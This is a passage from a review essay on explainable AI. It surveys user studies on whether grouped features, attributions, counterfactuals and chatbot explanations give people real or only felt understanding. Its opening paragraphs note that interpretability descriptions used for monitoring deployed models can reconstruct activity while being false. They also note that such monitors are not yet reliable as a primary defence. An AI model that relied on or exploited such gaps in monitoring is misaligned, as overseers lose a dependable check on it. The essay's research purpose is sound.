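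The outside researchers also trained their own versions on a smaller, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. They started one version with deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, its descriptions accounted for 68% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 70% for a version with a normal start, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The researchers used a fifth as much text as Anthropic had for that model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But descriptions can clearly reconstruct a model's activity accurately without being true, just as concepts could be accurate and still allow leakage.

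Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to statements that recur at several points in a text, and checking any conclusion with another method. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitors on deployed models, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

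## Do people reason better with grouped or with detailed features?

Even an accurate name for a group of features may not help people reason about a model, though grouping can help memory. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) applies this idea to explanations and calls their basic units cognitive chunks. A chunk can be a raw feature or a named combination, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. An explanation can also define its own chunks, for example by defining "financial stability" from income and debt and using it to explain a loan decision.

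Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that building chunks this way could limit how much a reader has to process at once, and they leave the idea for others to test. But the reader would also have to learn what the new chunk means.

### Recipes and medicine for aliens

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people reason better with grouped or detailed features. The same team, joined by a new lead author, followed up in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They invented a system that recommended meals or medicine to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or illness. The screen showed observations about an alien, the system's rules, and a dictionary that, for instance, listed bagels, rice and pasta as grains.

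In one example from the 2018 study, one rule is that an alien who is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". A second rule is to recommend fruit and grains if it is the weekend and windy. The unnamed version of such a question would have the same logic, but the second rule would use "coughing or checking the news" in place of "windy".

The experiments used three types of question:

- **Simulation:** participants chose a meal or medicine that the rules would recommend. This is the forward simulation test.
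- **Verification:** participants saw a recommendation and checked whether it followed from the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** participants said whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation was right.

Narayanan and colleagues asked only verification questions, while Lage and colleagues asked all three types. Both teams expected names to save time, but participants were faster without them. The table shows how the results changed when concepts had no name:

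| Study | Scenario | Response time | Rating | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | Recipes | −15.3 seconds | +0.30 | 1 to 10, higher is better |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Medicine | −11.8 seconds | +0.37 | 1 to 10, higher is better |
| Lage and colleagues | Recipes | −7.9 seconds | −0.12 | 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) |
| Lage and colleagues | Medicine | −13.0 seconds | −0.23 | 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) |

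People preferred the unnamed version in all four cases; the ratings have opposite signs because the scales run in opposite directions. Narayanan and colleagues do not say which end of their scale is better, but ratings fell as the rules got longer, which suggests that higher is better. After correction for the number of tests, all four differences in time are statistically significant, but the only significant difference in ratings is the −0.23. The text of the 2019 paper repeatedly attributes results to the opposite scenario from the one in its tables, so the last two rows may be swapped.

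Naming the concepts made no significant difference to accuracy in either study. The estimates slightly favoured unnamed concepts in 2018 and named ones in 2019. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions probably took people longer instead of causing more mistakes. The analysis also left out everyone who failed the practice questions. In the 2019 experiments on naming, it excluded 183 of 300 people, nearly all for this reason and a few for taking too long. Those who struggled most with the rules might have reacted differently to the names.

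### Why the names cost time

Part of the delay came from having more to read, since each named concept adds a line of definition. In the 2018 study, each extra line of rules added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, and questions had three concepts on average. The added lines could explain about 10 of the 11.8 seconds for medicine and 11 of the 15.3 seconds for recipes. In the 2019 study, an extra line added only about a second, so most of the delay must have had another cause. Participants probably lost time going back and forth between the definitions and the rules.

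The names could also save little reading, if any, because each concept in the 2019 study appeared only twice. Writing out a two-term definition both times takes four terms. Naming it takes five: the two in the definition, the name beside them, and the name again in each of two rules. If the concept appeared ten times, naming it would cut the total from 20 terms to 13.

There are better reasons to doubt that the result applies to features like "participation". Nobody could have guessed that "windy" covered coughing, so participants had to look it up. Every question was about a different alien, so they never used a concept they had already learned. A loan officer who has worked with debt-to-income ratios for years does not need to look up the definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected experts to bring their own chunks to an explanation, and the argument that people decide by gist also relies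 on terms that readers already understand. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity matters, and cite earlier research in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

An applicant who reads "financial stability" for the first time is closer to the position of the participants in these experiments, with one important difference. The participants had to check what "windy" meant before they could answer, whereas the applicant can read the whole letter without finding out what "financial stability" includes. The experiments therefore mainly measured the time it takes to check definitions, roughly 3 to 5 seconds per concept. That is little time to spend on a loan decision if it prevents a misreading. The delay would matter more to someone who reads hundreds of explanations a day, but that person would soon know the definitions.

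### Categories and numbers

Designers can also simplify a single feature by replacing its many values with a few categories, as semantic binning does with elevation. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared how well people learn about categorical and numerical features. The 127 participants used a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used three numerical features (units of alcohol, body weight and how long the person had been drinking) and two categorical ones (gender and whether their stomach was full or empty).

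Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people and received feedback each time. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, for example that drinking 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the outcome. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and each question asked them to consider one particular feature.

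Practice made people more accurate on the categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, but not on any of the numerical features. In the second half, they did better on both categorical features than on weight or duration. This happened in all three groups, so it seems to have come from experience with the cases more than from the explanations. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of different values matters more than the type of feature. Their cases included 60 durations and 36 weights, but only two values each for gender and stomach fullness.

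The explanations had a bigger effect on how people felt than on how well they predicted:

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but not significantly more accurate. Participants gave these ratings once, at the end, so the study cannot show whether they felt they understood gender better than weight.

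The results give designers some reason to prefer categories, and Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find "change your credit score from bad to good" easier to understand than "from 3.4 to 4.6". But the study compared different features, not the same feature in two forms, so gender may be easier to learn about than weight for reasons unrelated to how many values it has. Categories can also make the right answer impossible to work out. In one of the study's sample explanations, Mary would have been under the limit if she had weighed 80 kg instead of 75. Someone who knew only that Mary weighed "70 to 85 kg" could not tell whether she was under the limit.

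### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of having fewer features in four experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of features. For some participants, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For others, it used these and six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Only some participants could see the weights.

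Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, except for one unusual apartment near the end. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 998 people estimated what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights did best. This makes sense, since they only had to add $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjust by a constant. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, by contrast, music listeners understood the program best when they had the fullest explanation. However, they had to say what the program took into account, while the people in this experiment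 had to work out a number.

Being able to predict the model's answers did not make people use it better. Participants would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately by copying the model, but those who saw the simple model with its weights followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without weights. Those who saw the simple model reported slightly more confidence that it was right, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average.

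The researchers also tested whether people could spot a serious mistake by the model. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each extra bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The number of features in the model had no strong effect on how much people corrected it.

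Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In a later experiment, they added a message in red that pointed it out, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. They describe the problem as information overload, but that experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are not much information. Where people direct their attention may therefore matter more than how much they have to read. Another experiment supports this interpretation, because when people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they knew about the model, those who later saw the weights corrected the mistake as well as those who didn't.

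None of this is direct evidence about abstraction, because the simpler model left features out instead of combining them. Grouping could have made the mistake harder to catch. If the screen had combined bedrooms and bathrooms into "rooms: 4", an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms would have looked the same as one with two of each. People could correct the model because they could see the detailed values, even when the model's explanation included only two features.

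*CoAX* (2026) suggests that extra features can sometimes help. It reports experiments on a computer model of how people reason, which had to learn how an AI rated wines. Showing more attributes of each wine made this simulated user less accurate when it had no explanation, but more accurate when it also had attributions. This conflicts with the poor results for eight visible weights, but a simulated user is much weaker evidence than 998 real ones.

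### Shapes in images and phrases in text

The choice of unit is even more open for images, where a single pixel means almost nothing. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides an image into connected shapes of similar brightness, which can lie inside one another. The software labels each shape with one of eight sizes and a type, such as "circle" or "elongated", and then estimates a Shapley value for each shape. This allows explanations in words, for instance that a large elongated structure supported the prediction.

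Prabhakaran and colleagues compared their method with others in a study of 43 people and 976 trials. In one task, participants saw only the parts of a photograph that a method had marked as important, and guessed what the object was. In another, they saw several explanations of the same prediction side by side and chose the one they found easiest to interpret:

| Method | Guessed the object | Chosen as best |
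|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map of important areas) | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| SHAP-BPT (nested regions) | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP (rectangular regions) | 81.6% | – |

Participants clearly preferred MorphoSHAP but guessed slightly more accurately with Grad-CAM. The two-point gap could easily be chance, given fewer than a thousand trials across four methods, so the two methods may be equally good for this task. MorphoSHAP was also the fastest, with a median of 6.78 seconds per image.

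Prabhakaran and colleagues call the guessing task forward simulation, but people could do it without knowing anything about the model. Someone who sees a dog's head will say "dog" whatever the network relied on. The task also did not test the names of the shapes, which are the new part of the explanation. The methods differ in more than their units, since Grad-CAM does not use Shapley values.

For text, *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the units. In its example, a language model advises a customer against a restaurant. The user first gets an attribution for each sentence, and a sentence about the restaurant and another about the customer score highest. The user then splits the sentences into phrases, which shows that the model responded to the facts that steak tartare is the only dish and that the customer won't eat raw meat. A measure of fidelity rose from 0.77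 to 0.96.

Starting with large units and splitting only the important ones keeps an explanation short without hiding the detail. But the user has to know where to split, and people without machine-learning experience found the tool harder to learn. Four experts compared explanations that users had made this way with those from two automatic methods, and judged the users' explanations the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. Boyle and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the language model better.

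### The same attributes, grouped and in full

To find out whether grouping causes false understanding, researchers would have to show people the same features at different levels of abstraction, then measure both how well they understand and how well they think they understand. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) comes close to this. Its 99 participants learned to classify fictitious flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example by whether a flower had a scent. For each kind, they studied two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without explanations and rated their confidence after each answer.

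The explanations came from explicit logical rules. A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. Flowers that grow in water or mud need water. Each participant saw one of four versions:

| Version | What the explanation of a flower's scent mentions |
|---|---|
| Full | Spiky leaves, a habitat of water, a large head |
| Clustered | Spiky leaves, a habitat of "water or mud", a large head |
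| Reduced | A habitat of water, a large head |
| Clustered and reduced | A habitat of "water or mud", a large head |

The reduced versions could leave out the leaves because every flower in the set had spiky ones. Clustering made people more accurate, and leaving out irrelevant details made them faster. People's confidence did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.19). If clustering had created false understanding, confidence should have risen more than accuracy, and there was no sign of that. But with about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on confidence. The effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

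The clustered explanation contained more information about the rule, so it may also have helped for a reason that has little to do with abstraction. Someone whose examples all grew in water would have to guess whether a flower in mud has a scent, while "water or mud" gives the answer. "Participation" instead removes information, because it leaves out the names of the activities it combines. "Water or mud" is closer to a label such as "participation (videos and homework only)", so Saribatur and colleagues' result supports labels that list what they cover.

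The study also used rules, which are either satisfied or not, so it could not show how people handle attributions that add up or cancel out. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) did measure both kinds of understanding, using explanations of how software picks something for a group of people with different tastes. More detailed explanations made no significant difference to participants' scores or to how well they thought they understood. However, the researchers varied the amount of detail in the explanations and whether they included a graph, and kept the features in the same form.

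## Does feeling that one understands match what tests show?

Testing whether people understand a model as well as they think they do requires measuring both actual and perceived understanding in the same people, which few researchers have done. When Chromik, Eiband and colleagues wrote *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), they knew of no earlier systematic attempt with explanations of AI. They adapted the procedure Rozenblit and Keil had used with zippers and can openers to Shapley values.

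### Five self-ratings of a loan model

Participants played private lenders on a fictitious website. A random forest predicted each applicant's risk of missing a repayment from seven features, such as gender, education, credit history and number of dependants. The screen showed 16 applications in a spreadsheet-like table. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk from a baseline of 32%, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed its Shapley value. For one applicant, for example, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load new applications, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

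Forty people, recruited through a university, took part on a video call with a moderator. Another 107, nearly all graduates, did the study online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the model's features, a 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they understood the effect of each value and how values interact.

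| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Saw predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| 2. Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| 3. Wrote an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| 4. Answered eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| 5. Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight questions asked which of five ranges the predicted risk fell in, and two asked for the riskiest or safest of three applications. Guessing would give an average of 1.86 right answers. After studying the explanations, participants averaged 2.85 with a moderator and 2.66 online, about one more than guessing. Until they saw their scores, the online participants felt that the explanations had helped.

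### Was the rating too high?

The online results are weaker evidence than they seem for Chromik and colleagues' conclusion that people fell for the illusion. Online participants' ratings hardly moved when they wrote their accounts or answered the questions, then fell by a full point after they saw how many of their predictions matched the model's. A bad score can lower anyone's opinion of themselves, whether or not that opinion was too high. The size of the fall did depend on the score, which suggests that people were responding to the information. But online participants lowered their ratings even when they got five of the eight predictions right, well over twice what guessing would give.

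The evidence from the moderated group is more convincing, because its average rating fell by 0.65 after the writing stage, before anyone had received a mark. These participants also spent longer on the task, with 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 minutes online. People may notice the gaps in their knowledge only if they seriously try to explain. A moderator's presence may also make people modest. The judges' scores that Körner and colleagues collected show that a fall after explaining does not prove the earlier rating wrong.

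A more basic difficulty is that the scale and the test measured different things. Someone who chose 4 claimed to know which features mattered more than others. Placing an applicant's risk within a range of 20 percentage points also requires knowing the size of each effect and having some idea of the interactions, which is close to what the scale called 7. A person could therefore be right to choose 4 and still fail most of the questions. The marking was also strict, counting "0–20%" as just as wrong as "81–100%" if the model put the risk at 29%. Participants were off by an average of 1.07 ranges with a moderator and 1.22 online, where guessing would give 1.7, so many wrong answers were near misses.

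The study also did not test participants before showing them the explanations. Online ratings rose by 0.42 when the explanations appeared, and some of that rise may have reflected a real improvement in understanding.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. All six noticed that features interact, one of them because a single cell had an unusually strong colour, but they often misjudged how much the interactions mattered. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. Such conclusions sometimes left out another feature that also had an effect, such as gender. Some participants assumed that increasing a feature must always move the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Because all six noticed interactions, the study qualifies the argument that a list of familiar parts gives readers no sign that anything is missing. The participants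 got such a sign from seeing sixteen cases side by side, but an applicant who receives one list of attributions has nothing to compare it with.

Everyone in the study saw the same seven features in the same form, so the study cannot show whether merging them would have widened the gap between ratings and scores. It does suggest that people can be overconfident even without abstract labels, since "education" and "credit history" are very ordinary features.

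### Questions that the explanation cannot answer

People can also have false understanding when they confidently believe something that an explanation does not show. The 200 participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* judged statements about models that predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so any mistakes were the participants' own.

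Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. One statement could be judged true or false from the explanation. For the other, the correct answer was "cannot infer from the explanation".

| Explanation | Content | Right about what it contained | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how one person's prediction changes as two features change | 85% | About 24% |
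| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change to two features that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | The equation or the tree | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so for three of the explanations, people did worse than chance on questions about the missing information.

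The mistakes are understandable. A decision surface for BMI and glucose shows how one person's prediction would change if those two values changed. Most participants thought it also ranked the two features against the other five, which it does not. One of the statements about feature importance was that increasing BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. Anyone who knows a little about diabetes might answer "true" and may well be right about the model, but they would be wrong to think they had learned it from the explanation.

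Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanations contained the information asked about, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, but when the information was missing, those who erred were more confident than those who recognised the gap. That difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two. Part of it may come from the wording, because "cannot infer" sounds like doubt, and someone who is sure that a chart lacks the answer may still hesitate to choose 100.

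Participants found decision surfaces and feature importance the easiest to understand, and these were also the explanations whose gaps they recognised least. Critics of easy explanations predict this pattern, but it rests on only four explanations, each tested with one statement of each type, and some statements were more tempting than others. The pattern also did not hold across individuals, since people who scored well on what the explanations contained did about as well on the gaps as everyone else. Easy formats may lead to misreading, but these results give no sign that understanding an explanation makes someone more likely to misread it.

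### Do people simply avoid "cannot infer"?

Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.875 of the eight questions, although it was the correct answer to four. The researchers took the low number as a sign of effort, since a bored participant might have chosen it by default. But participants may also have avoided it because quiz questions usually have answers and choosing "cannot infer" can feel like admitting failure.

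The approximate figures in the table add up to about 1.1 correct uses of "cannot infer" per person, which leaves nearly 0.8 for questions that the explanation did answer. Participants therefore chose it about 28% of the time when it was right and 19% of the time when it was wrong. Reluctance to choose it probably explains why both rates are low, but not why they are so close, since people who were merely reluctant would still have chosen it mostly when it was right. It seems much more likely that participants couldn't tell which questions the explanation could answer.

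### Does expertise help?

In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use popular explanation software on a model that predicted from census data who earned more than $50,000. Six used a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each drawn as a chart, and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data, chosen after interviews about what goes wrong in practice:

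| Fault | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| One kind of employer under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, which divided its importance between two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which may no longer apply | 10 of 11 |

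The researchers asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work well, so the last row is a weak test of whether participants would notice that fault themselves. For the other faults, they asked only how a feature related to income, and most participants described the chart without questioning it. In the chart for age, the predictions spiked at exactly 38. The four faults that participants tended to miss all concerned how the features were prepared: duplicate names, a repeated feature, bins and imputed values.

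Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Despite standard tutorials, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. They leaned towards deploying a model even when they found something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations until they made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less, so expertise seems to offer some protection, but it is hard to say how much without a group of laypeople doing the same tasks. Missing a planted fault also differs somewhat from overrating one's understanding, though several participants evidently trusted the software because it was public and produced charts.

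*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* suggests that training has limited benefits. Participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 2.74 out of 4 on what the explanations contained, compared with 2.46 for the rest, but were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. Participants with more years of education scored slightly better on both. Few participants knew much about machine learning, so we can infer little about specialists from these results.

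### Text that raises the ratings

By 2026, designers could easily ask a language model to explain a confusing chart. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured how people react to such explanations. Each of 128 participants saw seven charts, including SHAP and LIME plots and a heat map of a circuit board, once alone and once beside a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The charts kept their original feature labels, some of which may have been obscure.

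With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, and people who had rarely used such charts gained the most. An earlier round with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension. They acknowledge that the text may have given people real understanding or only the illusion of it, and their data fit either possibility. The study is good evidence about how explanations feel to people, as is the October 2026 comparison in which people preferred explanations with familiar features.

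The cause is uncertain. The researchers had instructed the language model to end each text by saying how the chart helps real users, and to mention improvements in accuracy where it could. The text beside the circuit board reported that such heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A sentence like that can make people trust a model without explaining how it works. Perceived understanding also rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points. The texts were several short paragraphs long, yet people spent only about 5% longer on the page, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Either the text saved them time puzzling over the chart, or many of them skimmed it.

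The text about the circuit board included a warning that the highlights show where the model found an anomaly, not why it occurred or what type of defect it was. If people absorbed warnings like this, their understanding may have actually improved. Whether it did matters a good deal, because trust rose almost entirely among people whose perceived understanding also rose.

### Leaky explanations

Three of the researchers who had devised the "cannot infer" questions wanted to know why people answer them so badly. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. A fictitious applicant, Alex, had scored 31. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time:

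- **Attributions**, calculated with SHAP.
- **A counterfactual**, giving the smallest changes that would reach a better score.
- **ICE curves** (short for individual conditional expectation), each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature took other values and the rest stayed fixed.

The researchers asked the same four questions about each explanation, and no explanation contained enough information to answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants worked out an answer that the explanation did not support.

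| Question | Attributions | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | Answered | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature raise or lower the score? | Answered | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Answered |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Answered | Answered |

Participants went wrong more by inventing rules to draw further conclusions from the charts than by misreading them. One saw that three features had negative attributions and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Another decided that on-time payment mattered most because it "has the steepest curve". Steepness is a poor guide to how much a feature contributed to an applicant's score, as the fictitious bank shows. In its model, income affects everyone's score in the same way, so applicants A and B have equally steep lines. But income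 contributed +0.25 to A's score and 0.00 to B's, because the software had given B an average income.

All nine also assumed that they could add up the effects of several changes by reading one curve after another. That works only if the features don't interact, and they may well interact in the neural network that produced Alex's score. If changing one feature is enough, a single curve is sufficient to answer the question.

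Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a term from programming, where an abstraction leaks if its users turn out to need the details it was supposed to hide. An explanation hides how the software produced it. This does no harm as long as readers ask only what the explanation was designed to answer. When they ask something else, they need the hidden details to know whether an answer is possible, and without them they guess. Abstracted features can leak in the same way, as "financial stability" does when an applicant asks what to change.

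### Why more explanations did not help

In the second part of each interview, participants saw all three explanations. Together, these contained the information needed to answer every question, but many participants still relied on the one they liked best. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, found that the attributions seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another could not make sense of the attributions and ignored them.

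Participants then asked a chatbot questions, and it replied with a suitable explanation. They got the right information but often kept the wrong idea. After reading about attributions, one person still regarded the features in a counterfactual as the important ones, and another said, "I would rather use ICE to find the information". The chatbot never told them their original inference was unsound, so they had no reason to give it up. Similarly, research on teaching has found that students revise a misconception more readily if a text says it is wrong, explains why, and gives the correct account than if it gives only the correct account.

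Nine interviews are enough to show that this happens but not how often. Participants also all went through the three parts in the same order. They defended their first answers aloud to an interviewer, which may have made them slower to change their minds than someone reading alone.

### A chatbot that points out the limits

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tries to correct the inference as well as answer the question. The user looks at one explanation and types questions about it. For each question, the software takes up to four steps:

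1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using notes that the researchers wrote about each type of explanation.
3. If the explanation cannot answer the question, it says so and gives the reason.
4. It then shows an explanation that can, and says why that one is suitable.

A language model handles the conversation, while ordinary code calculates the explanations so that the chatbot cannot make up the numbers.

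Xuan and colleagues tested it online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group received the explanation with a short note on what it communicates. A second could also talk to a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step. The third group had the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this:

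| Group | Attributions | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and shows another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full version improved on the short note by 37.0 percentage points for attributions and 44.2 for ICE curves. These are large gains for about six extra minutes, though people still missed more than a third of the gaps. The figures for the first group roughly replicate the earlier finding with different explanations, a different model and different participants.

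After using the chatbot, people were better at telling which questions the explanation could answer and which it could not, a distinction that participants in the earlier study could barely make. More than three-quarters of the questions they typed went beyond the explanation on the screen, so each person ran into its limits about nine times before the test. If they had only learned to say "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on the four test questions that the explanation did answer. Instead, accuracy on those rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions and by 13.4 points for ICE curves.

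It is less clear which part of the chatbot caused the improvement. Stating the limits helped by itself, and adding another explanation helped further. The trial had no group that received extra explanations without the limits. The researchers left it out because their interviews had suggested that it would fail, but they had interviewed only nine people. Part of the gain over the short note could also come from spending longer with the explanation. No one retook the test a week later, so the improvement may fade.

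The result for the short note suggests that designers can't rely on a line of text to prevent misreadings. People who read a note accurately describing what the explanation communicates still missed between 71% and 84% of its gaps. The trial used the same six features throughout, so it did not test labels such as "participation (videos and homework only)".

Participants in all three groups rated the explanation about equally easy to understand, despite very different test scores. However, people who learned only about the limits of the attributions rated them as less detailed than did people who had never heard of those limits, although both groups had seen the same kind of chart. The full chatbot, which also supplied the missing information, reversed that drop. A company that chose between explanations by customer satisfaction could easily discard the warnings that had helped its customers.

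## How to test whether people understand a feature

People who give an explanation similar ratings can still get very different test scores, so a designer needs questions with right and wrong answers to find out whether readers understand a feature. The questions have to cover what the reader needs to know. An applicant may know that "financial stability" combines income and debt, but not what a zero beside it means or how paying off a loan would change the score.

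### Questions about the feature, the explanation and the model

The table gives six kinds of question for the fictitious bank, assuming that it defines financial stability as rescaled income minus rescaled debt.

| What it tests | Sample question | Right answer | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature: restating it | Which of these count towards financial stability: income, savings, debt, missed payments? | Income and debt | Remember the wording of the definition |
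| Feature: recomputing it | What is the financial stability of someone who earns 56,000 and owes 18,000? | 1 − 1 = 0 | Put the numbers into the formula without knowing what a high value means |
| Explanation: what it leaves out | A's letter gives financial stability a contribution of 0.00. Does that show whether paying off debt would raise the score? | No | Answer "no" to every question of this kind |
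| Model: forward simulation | Someone in the West has average income and debt and no missed payments. Is their score above or below the average of 0.60? | Above (0.685) | Assume that people who pay on time score well |
| Model: counterfactual prediction | What would raise A's score from 0.50 to 0.75: halving the debt or a clean payment record? | Halving the debt (a clean record gives 0.70) | Pick the feature with the most negative attribution |
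| Model: error detection | The software reports a score of 0.40 for the person in the West. Is that a mistake? | Yes | Guess, and be right half the time |

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a stricter counterfactual test, in which people change one of the inputs themselves and succeed only if the AI's prediction changes too. This test is much harder to pass by guessing than a choice between two answers.

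Designers can prevent most of the other ways of passing without understanding by choosing cases carefully. For example, common sense wouldn't tell anyone that the bank's model gives applicants in the South 0.06 more than those in the North. For the counterfactual question, suppose an applicant owes 16,000 and has missed two payments. Debt has the more negative attribution (−0.15 against −0.10), but paying off 4,000 of it would raise the score by only 0.10, while having no missed payments would raise it by 0.20, so someone who always picks the most negative attribution would get this wrong. Designers also need to mix questions about what an explanation leaves out with questions it does answer, as in the studies that offered "cannot infer" as a choice.

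People can pass a forward simulation test without understanding anything when the explanation is a list of attributions. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so anyone who sees them for a new applicant can calculate that applicant's score by adding them to the average. The test should show only the new applicant's record.

People can also show that they understand a feature by producing examples of it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested descriptions of features learned inside language models on 24 specialists, who wrote three phrases that matched each description and one counterfactual. The bank could ask people to invent an applicant with a high income and low financial stability. People could not pass this test by reciting the definition, but someone would have to mark their answers.

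### Recomputing a feature from new data

Only one paper in Zytek and colleagues' literature search directly measured how interpretable features are with a user study, by asking people to recompute them. *Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms* (Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2017) aimed to explain an algorithm that picks the members of a social network who would best spread a message. An earlier project had used the algorithm to choose homeless young people to spread awareness of HIV, and shelter officials had asked why its choices were better than their own.

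The researchers tested 20 features that describe a selection of people in a network, such as their number of connections. They gave 35 online workers a definition and a worked example of each feature, then asked them to calculate its value for a new network. They used only the answers of the 21 workers who passed a validation task. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 1, the number of connections scored highest, at 1. Betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others, scored 0.

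Zytek and colleagues point out that asking people to calculate a feature by hand measures whether the feature is simulatable. It also measures patience and arithmetic. A network scientist who knows exactly what betweenness centrality means could easily miscalculate it.

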